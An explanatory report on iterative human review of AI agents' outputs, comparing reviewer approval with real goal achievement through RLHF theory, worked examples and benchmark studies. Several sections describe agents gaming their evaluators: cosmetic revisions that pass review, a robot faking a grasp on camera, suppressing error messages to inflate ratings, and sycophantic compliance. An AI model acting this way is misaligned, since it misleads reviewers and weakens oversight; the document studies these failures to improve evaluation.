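# Iterative human feedback on AI agents' work: goal achievement and reviewer satisfaction

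## How a review loop works and what it can improve

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps and produce a result, such as a report, a code change or a spreadsheet. Feedback on that work is iterative when a person, the reviewer, questions the result or asks for changes and then receives a new version to judge. One cycle of output, feedback and revised output is a revision round. A round can bring the work closer to the task's goal, but it can also remove only what the reviewer objected to and leave the work as wrong as before.

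Suppose a finance manager asks an agent for a spreadsheet of last quarter's spending by department. The agent adds up the invoices in a folder and delivers a table. The manager doubts the travel figure, 48,200 dollars, and asks where it came from. The agent lists eleven invoices, including one for a deposit that the hotel later refunded. The manager tells the agent to subtract the refund, and adds that the software column mixes euros with dollars. The agent sends a second version with both corrections. The manager checks those two places, finds no errors and approves. The spreadsheet has improved, but suppose the agent also counted one supplier's invoice twice, in a department the manager never asked about. Then the approved total is still wrong, and the manager probably trusts it more than before asking the questions.

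Ordinary software now includes loops like this. Apache Airflow, an open-source program for scheduling data-processing jobs, added one on 11 March 2026, according to the change log in Apache Airflow's *Package apache-airflow-providers-common-ai*. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes the procedure. After the agent produces an output, the job waits while a reviewer opens a chat window and approves the output, rejects it or requests changes with a written comment. Approval releases the output, rejection makes the job fail, and a request for changes produces a new version. By default, the reviewer sees at most five outputs and must approve or reject the fifth. An optional time limit covers all rounds combined, and the software stores every output and comment.

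The documentation's example job is a three-bullet summary of a quarterly sales report, and a sample reviewer comment reads, "Mention that Atlas Pro drove most of the growth." The comment contains a factual claim, but no step in the review procedure checks the claim or the summary against the sales figures. If the reviewer has misremembered the product, an agent that follows the comment will add an error to the summary. Sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear) makes the agent more likely to follow it.

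### Feedback within a task and feedback in training

The manager's comments changed the spreadsheet but not the model behind the agent. Within a task, feedback is more text for the model to process before it generates the next version. The agent may well mix euros and dollars again next quarter unless someone has added the correction to its standing instructions.

Developers can also collect verdicts from many tasks and use them to train the model to produce more of what reviewers liked. The same click may serve both purposes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many applications now ask users for preferences during everyday use, and that some developers train on the answers while others use them only to compare models.

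The best-known method for training on such verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they show people several answers to the same prompt, record which ones people prefer, and train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. Third, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers use a reward model because training needs far more verdicts than people could supply.

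The reward model assigns each answer a number, r, and developers fit these numbers to people's recorded choices with a formula:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison. An answer with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of winning, and one with a two-point lead has an 88% chance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this rule in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. The formula has no separate term for correctness, which counts only as far as the people comparing the answers could recognise it and preferred it. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer.

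Developers now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the human verdict with an automatic check, such as comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. Most of the human verdicts in RLHF have also not been about finished agent work. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, when the company trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment training (the part that shapes a model's conduct) was RLHF on chats without agentic tool use. Anthropic has since added other material, including documents about the principles it wants the model to follow and a wider range of training situations. Findings about RLHF from the period when it relied mostly on chats therefore call for some caution when applied to agent work such as spreadsheets and code changes.

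### Goal achievement and approval

Goal achievement means that an output does what the task was for, as judged by a check that does not depend on the reviewer's impression. For the spreadsheet, the check could be to add up the invoices again independently. Approval means that the reviewer accepts the output or rates it highly. The table sorts 100 invented outputs by both measures, and "rejected" includes outputs that the reviewer sent back for changes.

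| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The goal achievement rate here is 60% and the approval rate is 78%. The approval gap, which is the approval rate minus the goal achievement rate, is 18 percentage points. The reviewer approves 24 of the 40 wrong outputs, so the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs approved, is 60%.

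The approval gap also equals the number of wrong outputs approved minus the number of right outputs rejected (24 − 6 = 18). Because these two kinds of error offset each other, the gap can be misleading on its own. If a reviewer of 100 outputs approves 20 wrong ones and rejects 20 right ones, the gap is zero even though the reviewer misjudged 40 outputs.

Suppose the agent then revises the 22 rejected outputs and the reviewer approves ten of the new versions, all from the 16 that were wrong. Approval rises from 78 to 88. If the agent repaired those ten, goal achievement rises to 70 and the gap stays at 18 points. If it only reworded them so that the fault no longer showed, goal achievement stays at 60 and the gap widens to 28. The approval log is the same in both cases, and the 24 wrong outputs that the reviewer approved at the start remain unchanged because nobody sent them back.

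The false acceptance rate also needs care when compared across rounds. If the agent repaired the ten, 30 wrong outputs remain, and the reviewer has approved 24 of them, or 80%. The rate has risen because the repairs removed errors that the reviewer could see, even though the reviewer has let through no additional errors.

Work that is right but rejected is not always rare. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes by AI agents. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automated tests, even after allowing for noise in their verdicts. The noise was considerable. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted in the past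 and, without knowing who had written what, accepted only 68% of them.

Not all of the rejected work was correct. Some maintainers objected to style, but others found that a change did not solve the problem or broke other code. The tests had passed that work, so a check that does not depend on the reviewer can also be wrong. The agents, which date from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt each and no feedback. METR thinks better prompting and elicitation could resolve many of the remaining faults, and a revision round ought to fix faults of style that a maintainer can name.

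### Why reviewers approve wrong work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured the opposite error, accepting defective work. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Of 71 such cases with a usable outcome, participants handed on 43 with the defect still in place, a false acceptance rate of 61%. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The rate depends heavily on the choice of defects, since participants resolved 8% of cases in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, so 61% is not a reliable estimate for reviewers in general.

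Time may partly explain the missed defects. *Looks Fine to Me* reports that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defects, so the comparison does not prove that slower reading would have caught more. Still, reviewers have an incentive to approve changes without fully checking them, because clicking approve takes almost no effort compared with proper verification. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that verifying a code change properly involves reading every changed branch, working out the intended behaviour, running the relevant tests and comparing the result with the task. One participant in the Python study explained that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort.

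Reviewers also see only part of the work, and extra checks do not necessarily show them the part that matters. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of those it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own code. One planted defect made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would pass, and only a test with a refund or a careful reading of the code would expose the fault.

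Reviewers of agents that operate a web browser often rely on the agent's own log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a technology firm use such an agent. One participant, who was ordering food, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. The researchers later built a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than users of the old display. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a bad sign. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need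 to supervise agents' work while it is under way, because inspecting outputs alone cannot reliably catch errors.

Other reviewers do not know the right answer. In the Python study, beginners resolved 17% of the planted defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In five cases, participants ran a test whose output exposed the defect but did not recognise what the output meant.

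In training, a blind spot of this kind can shape the agent's behaviour. The people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues saw one or two seconds of movement at a time, took three to five seconds on average to answer, and were told to judge only what they saw in the clip. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by three of the researchers, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight, which made it look as if it had grasped them. This requires no intention to deceive, because the training favoured whatever the evaluators preferred on screen. The researchers kept the method and solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the image, which made depth easier to judge. The case shows that training on approval can go wrong in this way, but the post doesn't report how often such things happened.

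### When approval is the goal

For some tasks, the only standard of success is what a person likes. If the manager wants a friendlier covering letter to go with the spreadsheet and likes the third draft, that draft is a success. Lambert says much of the use of RLHF is for tasks like this, which involve style and preferences that are hard to quantify. The same OpenAI post describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. A backflip is hard to specify, but people can easily judge one from a clip because everything that matters about it is visible.

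For such tasks, it is useful to ask whether the verdict is stable, meaning whether the manager would still like the letter next week, and whether the people who receive it will like it. Asking whether approval exceeds goal achievement makes little sense. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users' idea of a correct result was subjective and shifted while the agent worked. Approval may therefore rise over several rounds because the agent brought the letter closer to what the manager wanted, or because the manager came to want something closer to what the agent had written.

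Most jobs mix the two kinds of standard. In the spreadsheet, the manager's approval settles the order of the columns, which has no right answer, but it is only evidence that the totals are correct. That evidence is weaker the more wrong totals the same manager would have approved. One remedy is a rubric, a written list of pass-or-fail criteria like those researchers use to grade agents on freelance jobs, which allows the factual items to be checked separately.

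## What theory predicts about repeated review

The finance manager in the spreadsheet example knew that the hotel had refunded a deposit. The agent was working from a folder of invoices and may have had no way to find that out, so the manager's comment let it produce a better spreadsheet than it could have alone. A comment such as "please double-check the totals" may not be needed, because the agent already has the invoices and might catch the same mistakes in an unaided retry (a new attempt without any feedback).

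### What a comment can add

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) gives a formula for systems that produce synthetic training data. An outside signal S can improve a system's information about a target X by at most I(X; S | D), which is how much S reveals about X to someone who already has the data D. In a review, X is the result the client wants, D is everything the agent already has, and S is the comment. If the agent could have derived the comment from D, this amount is zero. However, the formula does not account for effort. An agent that has every invoice can still add them up wrongly, and a second pass may correct the sum without any new facts.

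A bare verdict contains very little information, and a written comment can contain far more. *Re-Search* (2026) analyses a game in which a model asks questions about a hidden solution, and proves that T answers, each from a fixed set of A options, carry at most T × log2(A) bits. Five yes-or-no verdicts therefore carry at most five bits, enough to single out one of 32 possibilities. If the reviewer stops at the first approval, only six records can occur (approval in one of the five rounds, or never), and the limit falls to about 2.6 bits.

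How much more depends on the comment. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that has to find a hidden chain of L correct steps, with k options for each step. The table shows how their measure of the problem's difficulty grows under each kind of feedback. The last column gives orders of magnitude for four steps with ten options each, not exact numbers of attempts.

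| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Four steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is right | k^L | 10,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | k × L | 40 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 4 |
| The full correct chain | constant | 1 |

An agent told only whether its work is right or wrong may have to try whole chains of steps one after another. If it knows where the first mistake is, it can get one step right at a time, and if it is given a correction, it doesn't have to search for the right step. The result assumes that the agent can interpret the feedback and that the feedback is unbiased, so it does not cover a manager who misremembers the refund.

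Experiments broadly agree. In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested a small model on school mathematics problems, which contain everything needed for the answer. They gave the model up to eight turns and, after each wrong answer, told it only that the answer was wrong and to try again. It did about as well as with eight independent attempts. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their own or another model's answers in up to five passes, and nearly all of the information gain came in the first pass.

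Users' comments made more difference in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). On 1,000 naturalistic examples, a large model resolved the issue 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. A small model resolved it 53% of the time with the feedback and 26% without it. The score covers only that issue, not whether the rest of the response was right.

### When each revision is a fresh attempt

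Even a verdict without comments can improve the final output, because it determines which version the client gets. Suppose an agent gets 40% of first attempts right. The reviewer approves 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and stops at the first approval or after five rounds. If the reviewer rejects all five versions, the client gets the fifth.

Suppose an agent gets 40 of 100 tasks right, and the reviewer approves 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. In round one, the reviewer approves 36 right outputs and 18 wrong ones, 54 in total. The other 46, 4 right and 42 wrong, go back to the agent.

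Now suppose that each revision is a fresh attempt, with the same 40% chance of being right regardless of the feedback. The agent repairs 40% of the 42 wrong outputs (16.8) and spoils 60% of the 4 right ones (2.4), so goal achievement rises by 14.4 points to 54.4%. The reviewer approves 54% of the 46 new versions, as in round one, bringing total approval to 78.8%.

Each round leaves 46% of the remaining tasks without approval, so approval after n rounds is 1 − 0.46^n, or 97.9% after five rounds. Two thirds of the approved outputs are right (0.36 / 0.54), so 65.3% of all tasks end with an output that is both approved and right. A few right outputs that the reviewer never approved bring goal achievement to 65.5%. Goal achievement has risen by 25 points, and the gap between approval and goal achievement has grown from 14 points to 32.

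Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula. If a is the chance that an attempt is both right and approved, and s is the chance that it is approved at all, then the chance of ending with a right, approved output after N attempts is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N). This chance never exceeds a/s, here 66.7%, however large N becomes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same kind of ceiling for programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. If the reviewer approved only 10% of wrong outputs, the ceiling would rise to 86%.

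None of this improvement comes from the agent getting better at the task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe revision by two rates: the share of right answers that stay right, k, and the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, r. If the model revises every answer, then

new accuracy = k × old accuracy + r × (1 − old accuracy)

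and over many rounds accuracy approaches r / (1 − k + r). Their curves fitted the results closely when they put the same question to a model again without outside feedback. For fresh attempts, k and r are both 40%, and accuracy stays at 40% forever. The 25-point gain in the example is entirely due to the reviewer, who keeps right versions more often than wrong ones.

Revisions guided by informative comments should achieve the goal more often than fresh attempts. Suppose the comments let the agent fix 70% of the wrong outputs that reviewers send back and keep 95% of the right ones right. These figures are invented, but tests with simulated reviewers have measured real ones. One revision then raises goal achievement to 69%, compared with 54% for fresh attempts, and the approval gap is 19 points instead of 24. Even if the agent fixed every wrong output sent back, a gap of about 18 points would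 remain in the end, because reviewers approved some wrong outputs in round one.

A revision can also do harm. When an automatic check flags an answer, a second attempt may correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong, so the net gain can be close to zero. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing every flagged answer increased the number of correct answers by 8 out of 1,319 questions.

### When revisions are cosmetic

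Suppose instead that the agent only changes the wording and layout, so that right outputs stay right and wrong ones stay wrong. The reviewer judges each version afresh, with the same error rates as before. A right output then misses approval only if the reviewer rejects it five times, which has a chance of 0.1^5, or practically zero. A wrong output escapes approval with a chance of 0.7^5, about 17%, and so the reviewer ends up approving 83% of wrong outputs. In total:

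0.40 × 1.00 + 0.60 × 0.832 = 0.899

Approval has risen from 54% to 90% while goal achievement has stayed at 40%. The table compares the two kinds of revision. Its figures are percentages of tasks, and the gaps were calculated before rounding.

| Rounds allowed | Fresh attempts: approved | Fresh attempts: right | Fresh attempts: gap | Cosmetic: approved | Cosmetic: right | Cosmetic: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
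| 1 | 54.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 24.4 | 70.2 | 40.0 | 30.2 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 61.0 | 29.2 | 79.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
| 4 | 95.5 | 64.1 | 31.5 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 45.6 |
| 5 | 97.9 | 65.5 | 32.5 | 89.9 | 40.0 | 49.9 |

In the approval columns, only the approval rate of resubmitted versions hints at which agent is improving its work. With fresh attempts, the rate is 54% in every round. With cosmetic revisions, it drops to 35% in round two and 31% in round three. But a drop is weak evidence of cosmetic revision, since it also appears when some tasks are harder than others.

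Much of the damage comes from stopping at the first approval, because a wrong output gets five chances to pass and the reviewer can't withdraw an approval. If the reviewer instead gave all five verdicts on an output that changed only cosmetically, and went with the majority, they would approve 99% of right outputs and only 16% of wrong ones. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a single acceptance is not enough evidence when wrong answers can pass, and distinguishes repeated checks of one answer from repeated attempts at an answer. The majority rule helps only with repeated checks, and only if the verdicts are independent.

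### Which assumptions matter

The least realistic assumption in the cosmetic case is that a reviewer's verdicts are independent from round to round. If reviewers always repeated their first verdict, approval would stay at 54% however many rounds there were. If they were instead satisfied as soon as the offending sentence was gone, they might approve nearly everything in round two, so 90% is not an upper limit.

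Language models tend to repeat their mistakes when they act as judges. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 51% to 53%. On a set of science questions, it cut that rate by a quarter. Whether a second opinion helps may therefore depend on whether the second judge makes the same mistakes.

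Fresh attempts are not independent either, because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks. One model in Iyengar's data solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts produced at least one right answer for 61% of the problems, compared with the 96% expected if every problem had been equally hard.

If the agent in the example has a 70% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, the average is still 40%. After five rounds, approval is 95% but goal achievement is only 55%, a gap of 40 points instead of 32. Of the outputs approved in round one, 67% are right, compared with 29% of those approved in round five, because by then mostly hard tasks remain. In the extreme case, where the agent always succeeds on 40% of tasks and never on the rest, fresh attempts produce exactly the same figures as cosmetic revisions.

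Stopping earlier may then be better than continuing. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each faulty program that passed the tests, and found that the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computing was free. When a wrong result does much more harm than a right one does good, the best number could be zero.

A reviewer's error rates also depend on which agent did the work. Iyengar compared programs by 17 models, using a basic set of tests as the reviewer and a more thorough set to identify wrong programs. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Human reviewers may behave differently from automatic tests, but the result is a reason to remeasure a reviewer's false acceptance rate whenever the agent changes.

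### When approval becomes the target

In both worked cases, the reviewer approves 30% of wrong outputs throughout. Suppose this is because 18 of the 60 wrong outputs have faults the reviewer cannot see, while the faults in the other 42 are visible. If developers train the agent on approvals, outputs with hidden faults earn the same reward as correct ones, and training makes both more common. The agent might still get 60 of 100 tasks wrong, but with hidden faults in 36 of them. The false acceptance rate would then double to 60%, even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

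This is a form of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Applied to review, the law predicts that the harder a process selects for approval, the weaker approval becomes as evidence of good work. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the law to a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin later reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised.

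Goodhart's law does not specify how much harm comes from optimizing a measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the sum of the goal and a discrepancy. For an agent's output, the discrepancy is how much better the work looks than it is. An output may score very highly because it is good, because it looks better than it is, or both. The effect of strong selection depends on whether extreme quality or extreme discrepancy is more common.

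If goal and discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, each contributes to a very high score in proportion to its variance. When the goal has twice the variance of the discrepancy, outputs selected for scores around 9 have about 6 points of real quality and 3 of appearance. At scores around 12, the split is 8 and 4. Quality and the gap both rise, as with fresh attempts. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, even though the score becomes nearly useless for ranking the very top outputs.

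In their other example, extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme quality, and the largest ones tend to occur where quality is low. As selection gets stronger, quality falls toward its minimum. In a review, this would mean that some rare trick makes poor work look superb, and that a strong enough search will find it. A sample of ordinary reviews may well not include the trick, so a good match between approval and quality in that sample is limited reassurance.

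Noise alone can have a similar effect. When a measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies loops in which a model proposes changes to its own instructions and keeps a change if it scores better on a small test. Hu and Tang prove that if every proposal is slightly harmful and each test uses new questions, true performance drifts down even though every accepted change shows a gain on its test.

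In their experiments, scores on a reused set of 16 questions ended up 13 to 20 points above accuracy on separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Performance itself declined in exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones, so the safer conclusion is that scores in such loops overstate progress.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Goodhart's law does not specify what an agent trained on approval would do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) answers this for RLHF in which the evaluator sees only part of the agent's activity, such as a log. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. Training then favours behaviour that maximises the value the evaluator expects, J_obs, over behaviour that maximises the true value, J.

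For any course of events, the overestimation error is the amount by which the evaluator's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which the estimate falls short, or zero. With averages of these errors, Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference agent:

- Deceptive inflation: the average overestimation error is higher than the reference agent's, and so is J_obs.
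- Overjustification: the average underestimation error is lower than the reference agent's, and so is J.

An example about installing software, adapted from theirs with invented values, shows the first failure. A working installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error message is worth −4, and a failure whose message the agent has suppressed is worth −5 because the user discovers it later. Half of all attempts fail. With normal logging, the evaluator sees what happened, so the average rating and the average true value are both (6 − 4) / 2 = 1.

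If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed attempt leaves nothing in the log. The evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, worth −5, and an 80% chance that it never tried, worth 0, so it rates the empty log at −1. The average rating is (6 − 1) / 2 = 2.5, while the true average value is (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5. Training on the ratings favours suppression unless the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 80% or more.

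Overjustification happens when the evaluator is too quick to suspect that missing output means missing work. In another example by Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally prints no message, and an evaluator who sees none suspects that the agent skipped the installation. The agent can get a better rating by printing a long log that nobody wants to read. The researchers compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

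Their main theorem compares an agent that is optimal by the ratings but not in truth with one that is truly optimal but not optimal by the ratings. Relative to the second agent, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The first agent has a lower J and a higher J_obs, so its difference J_obs − J is larger. That difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the first agent must have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation or both.

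The theorem assumes unlimited comparison data, training that reaches the optimum, and observations fully determined by events. It does not estimate how large either failure would be in practice, and the accompanying experiments used simple simulated tasks with a simulated evaluator. Partial observation is not always harmful, because J_obs would equal J if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it.

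One remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the training method. In three of four test settings, this led Lang and colleagues' agent to the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had failed. It cannot always work, because some ratings are ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so nobody can tell from ratings of that log how much the evaluator would mind the messages being off. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the approach and gives a guarantee, which fails if the model of the evaluator's beliefs does not cover the real ones, as in ordinary RLHF under partial observation.

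*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) instead treats the agent and a monitor as opponents in a game where the evaluation has only partial evidence. *RLHS* (2025) objects that the theory leaves out what happens to users when they later act on what the agent told them. Even an evaluator who sees everything can mispredict those consequences, and experiments on training with human approval have examined this problem.

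Lang and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators question the agent about the parts they cannot see. This would bring evaluators closer to full observation, provided they can find out what the agent actually registered and express it in terms people understand.

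## Tests with simulated reviewers

The worked examples used an invented number for the share of errors that an agent repairs after a comment. Researchers can measure the real share by replacing the human with a simulated reviewer, a model or script that judges the agent's output and writes the feedback. They start from a benchmark, a set of tasks with known right answers, automatic tests or a rubric. The agent makes an attempt, the benchmark's check finds the faults, the simulated reviewer describes them in a message, and the agent tries again, often for up to five attempts in total. Such tests are cheap, and researchers can repeat the same tasks while changing only the feedback.

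### Separating feedback from extra attempts

An agent with five attempts will usually solve more tasks than an agent with one, even if the feedback is useless. To separate the two effects, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, compared two scores across seven benchmarks and 16 models. Pass@K is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of K independent attempts, each starting from the original task. Seq@K is the share that it solves within K successive attempts, when after every failure it also receives its earlier attempts and feedback on them. If x is the task, Y an attempt and F the feedback on it, then

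Pass@K = average chance that at least one of Y₁, …, Y_K passes, with each Y_t generated from x alone

Seq@K = average chance that at least one of Y₁, …, Y_K passes, with each Y_t generated from x, Y₁, F₁, …, Y_t−1, F_t−1

Pass@K therefore measures success from unaided retries. Both scores count a task as solved if any attempt passes, as though a perfect reviewer had picked the version to keep. The difference between them therefore comes from the feedback and the earlier attempts, not from selection.

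The difference can be very large. On a set of hard medical questions, GPT-5.2 had a Pass@5 of 7.5% and a Seq@5 of 80%. On CLBench DKR, a set of rubric-graded tasks that need specialised knowledge, Claude Opus 4.7 had scores of 7% and 50% respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of feedback, because Yen and colleagues used whichever kind of informative feedback had worked best on the same tasks. Across 26 pairings of a model and a benchmark, the gain from unaided retries had almost no correlation with the gain from feedback (−0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to +0.31). A developer who picks a model by its Pass@5 may therefore pick one that uses feedback poorly.

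When the feedback is only a score, independent retries can achieve most of the improvement that guided revision does. In *Review, Refine, Repeat*, Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, turn rough sketches of web pages into code. In one condition, the model generated several pages independently, and a program kept the one whose layout best matched the target. In the other, the model also saw its best and worst pages so far and tried to improve on them. A single attempt scored 17.9. With two attempts, independent retries scored 21.5 and guided revision 24.8. With six, the scores were 25.8 and 26.8, so independent retries had gained 7.9 points and guided revision 8.9. Guided revision's lead also shrank when the researchers made the scores noisier or less frequent.

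### What the reviewer has to know

Yen and colleagues used the DKR tasks to test which information makes feedback useful. They took the rubric criteria that a model's first attempt failed and measured how many its best later attempt met. They tested five models on 30 tasks each. In two of the four conditions, the same model or another one wrote comments as a critic, with access to the grading rubric in only one of the two.

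| What the model received before trying again | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unaided retry) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the news that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Comments from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Comments from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

More than a third of the failed criteria passed later without any feedback, partly because the measure uses the best of several later attempts. Reporting only the 73.8% would credit the reviewer with all of those passes, although about half would have happened anyway. The top three rows are too close to rank. A bare failure notice did between 11.5 points worse and 5.8 points better than an unaided retry (95% interval).

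Some of the rubrics contain requirements that a critic could hardly guess. In one task, the model plays a strength coach for women, and a user on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The rubric requires the coach to refuse and to state explicitly that the user's gender is the reason. A critic without the rubric might accept any polite refusal. Even with comments from a critic that had the rubric, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the netball team rather than the user's gender as the reason in all five attempts. Real clients also have requirements that they haven't written down, and a reviewer who doesn't share them may help as little as the critic without the rubric.

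In programming tasks, it was sometimes enough to tell the model only that its code had failed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within five attempts on two sets of short Python problems, MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro. "Test details" means that the model saw up to two failed tests, usually with the expected and actual output.

| Model | MBPP Pro: unaided | MBPP Pro: "failed" | MBPP Pro: test details | HumanEval Pro: unaided | HumanEval Pro: "failed" | HumanEval Pro: test details |
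|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

The failure notice raised Sonnet's success by 17 and 26 points, but it added at most 3.3 points for DeepSeek and Qwen. Yen and colleagues attribute this to Sonnet's ability to work out why its code failed. The programming problem contains most of the information a model needs, so a strong model can find its mistake when told only that its code is wrong. On the DKR tasks, where much of the missing information was in the rubric, the same notice raised success by only about one point on average.

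*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law, mathematics and the humanities, and found a similar contrast. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. In self-refinement, the model saw its own answer and could revise it or stop. In guided refinement, it also learned which items it had failed. The table shows the pass rates for four of the models.

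| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Across all 34 models, four rounds of self-refinement changed the pass rate by −2.5 to +2.6 points. The main obstacle was not knowing what to fix. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist, without saying how to satisfy it, 75.8% of its answers passed by the fifth turn. When they gave models feedback on only half of the checklist, the models mostly fixed that half and struggled with the rest.

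A critic can still help without having the answers to the tasks. Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolCritic*, trained a small model to recognise eight kinds of mistake that assistants make when using tools such as booking systems, for example making a booking before the user has supplied all the details. On dialogues with invented mistakes, the critic found about 90% of the errors, and about 80% of those it flagged were real. When other models could revise each reply once using the critic's feedback, their success was up to 13% higher than with the alternatives, which included asking the models to check their own work. Training on typical mistakes apparently made the feedback specific enough to help with tool use.

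### What agents do with the feedback

A low success rate after feedback can mean that the agent ignored the comment, or that it followed the comment and broke something else. Yen and colleagues examined 842 revisions from four of their benchmarks to tell these cases apart. In 22% of them, the new version satisfied none of the reviewer's requests, in 34% it satisfied some at least partly, and in 44% it satisfied all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels, and other Claude models wrote some of the revisions. A second model agreed with the labels on 80% of a sample, but less often on the DKR tasks.

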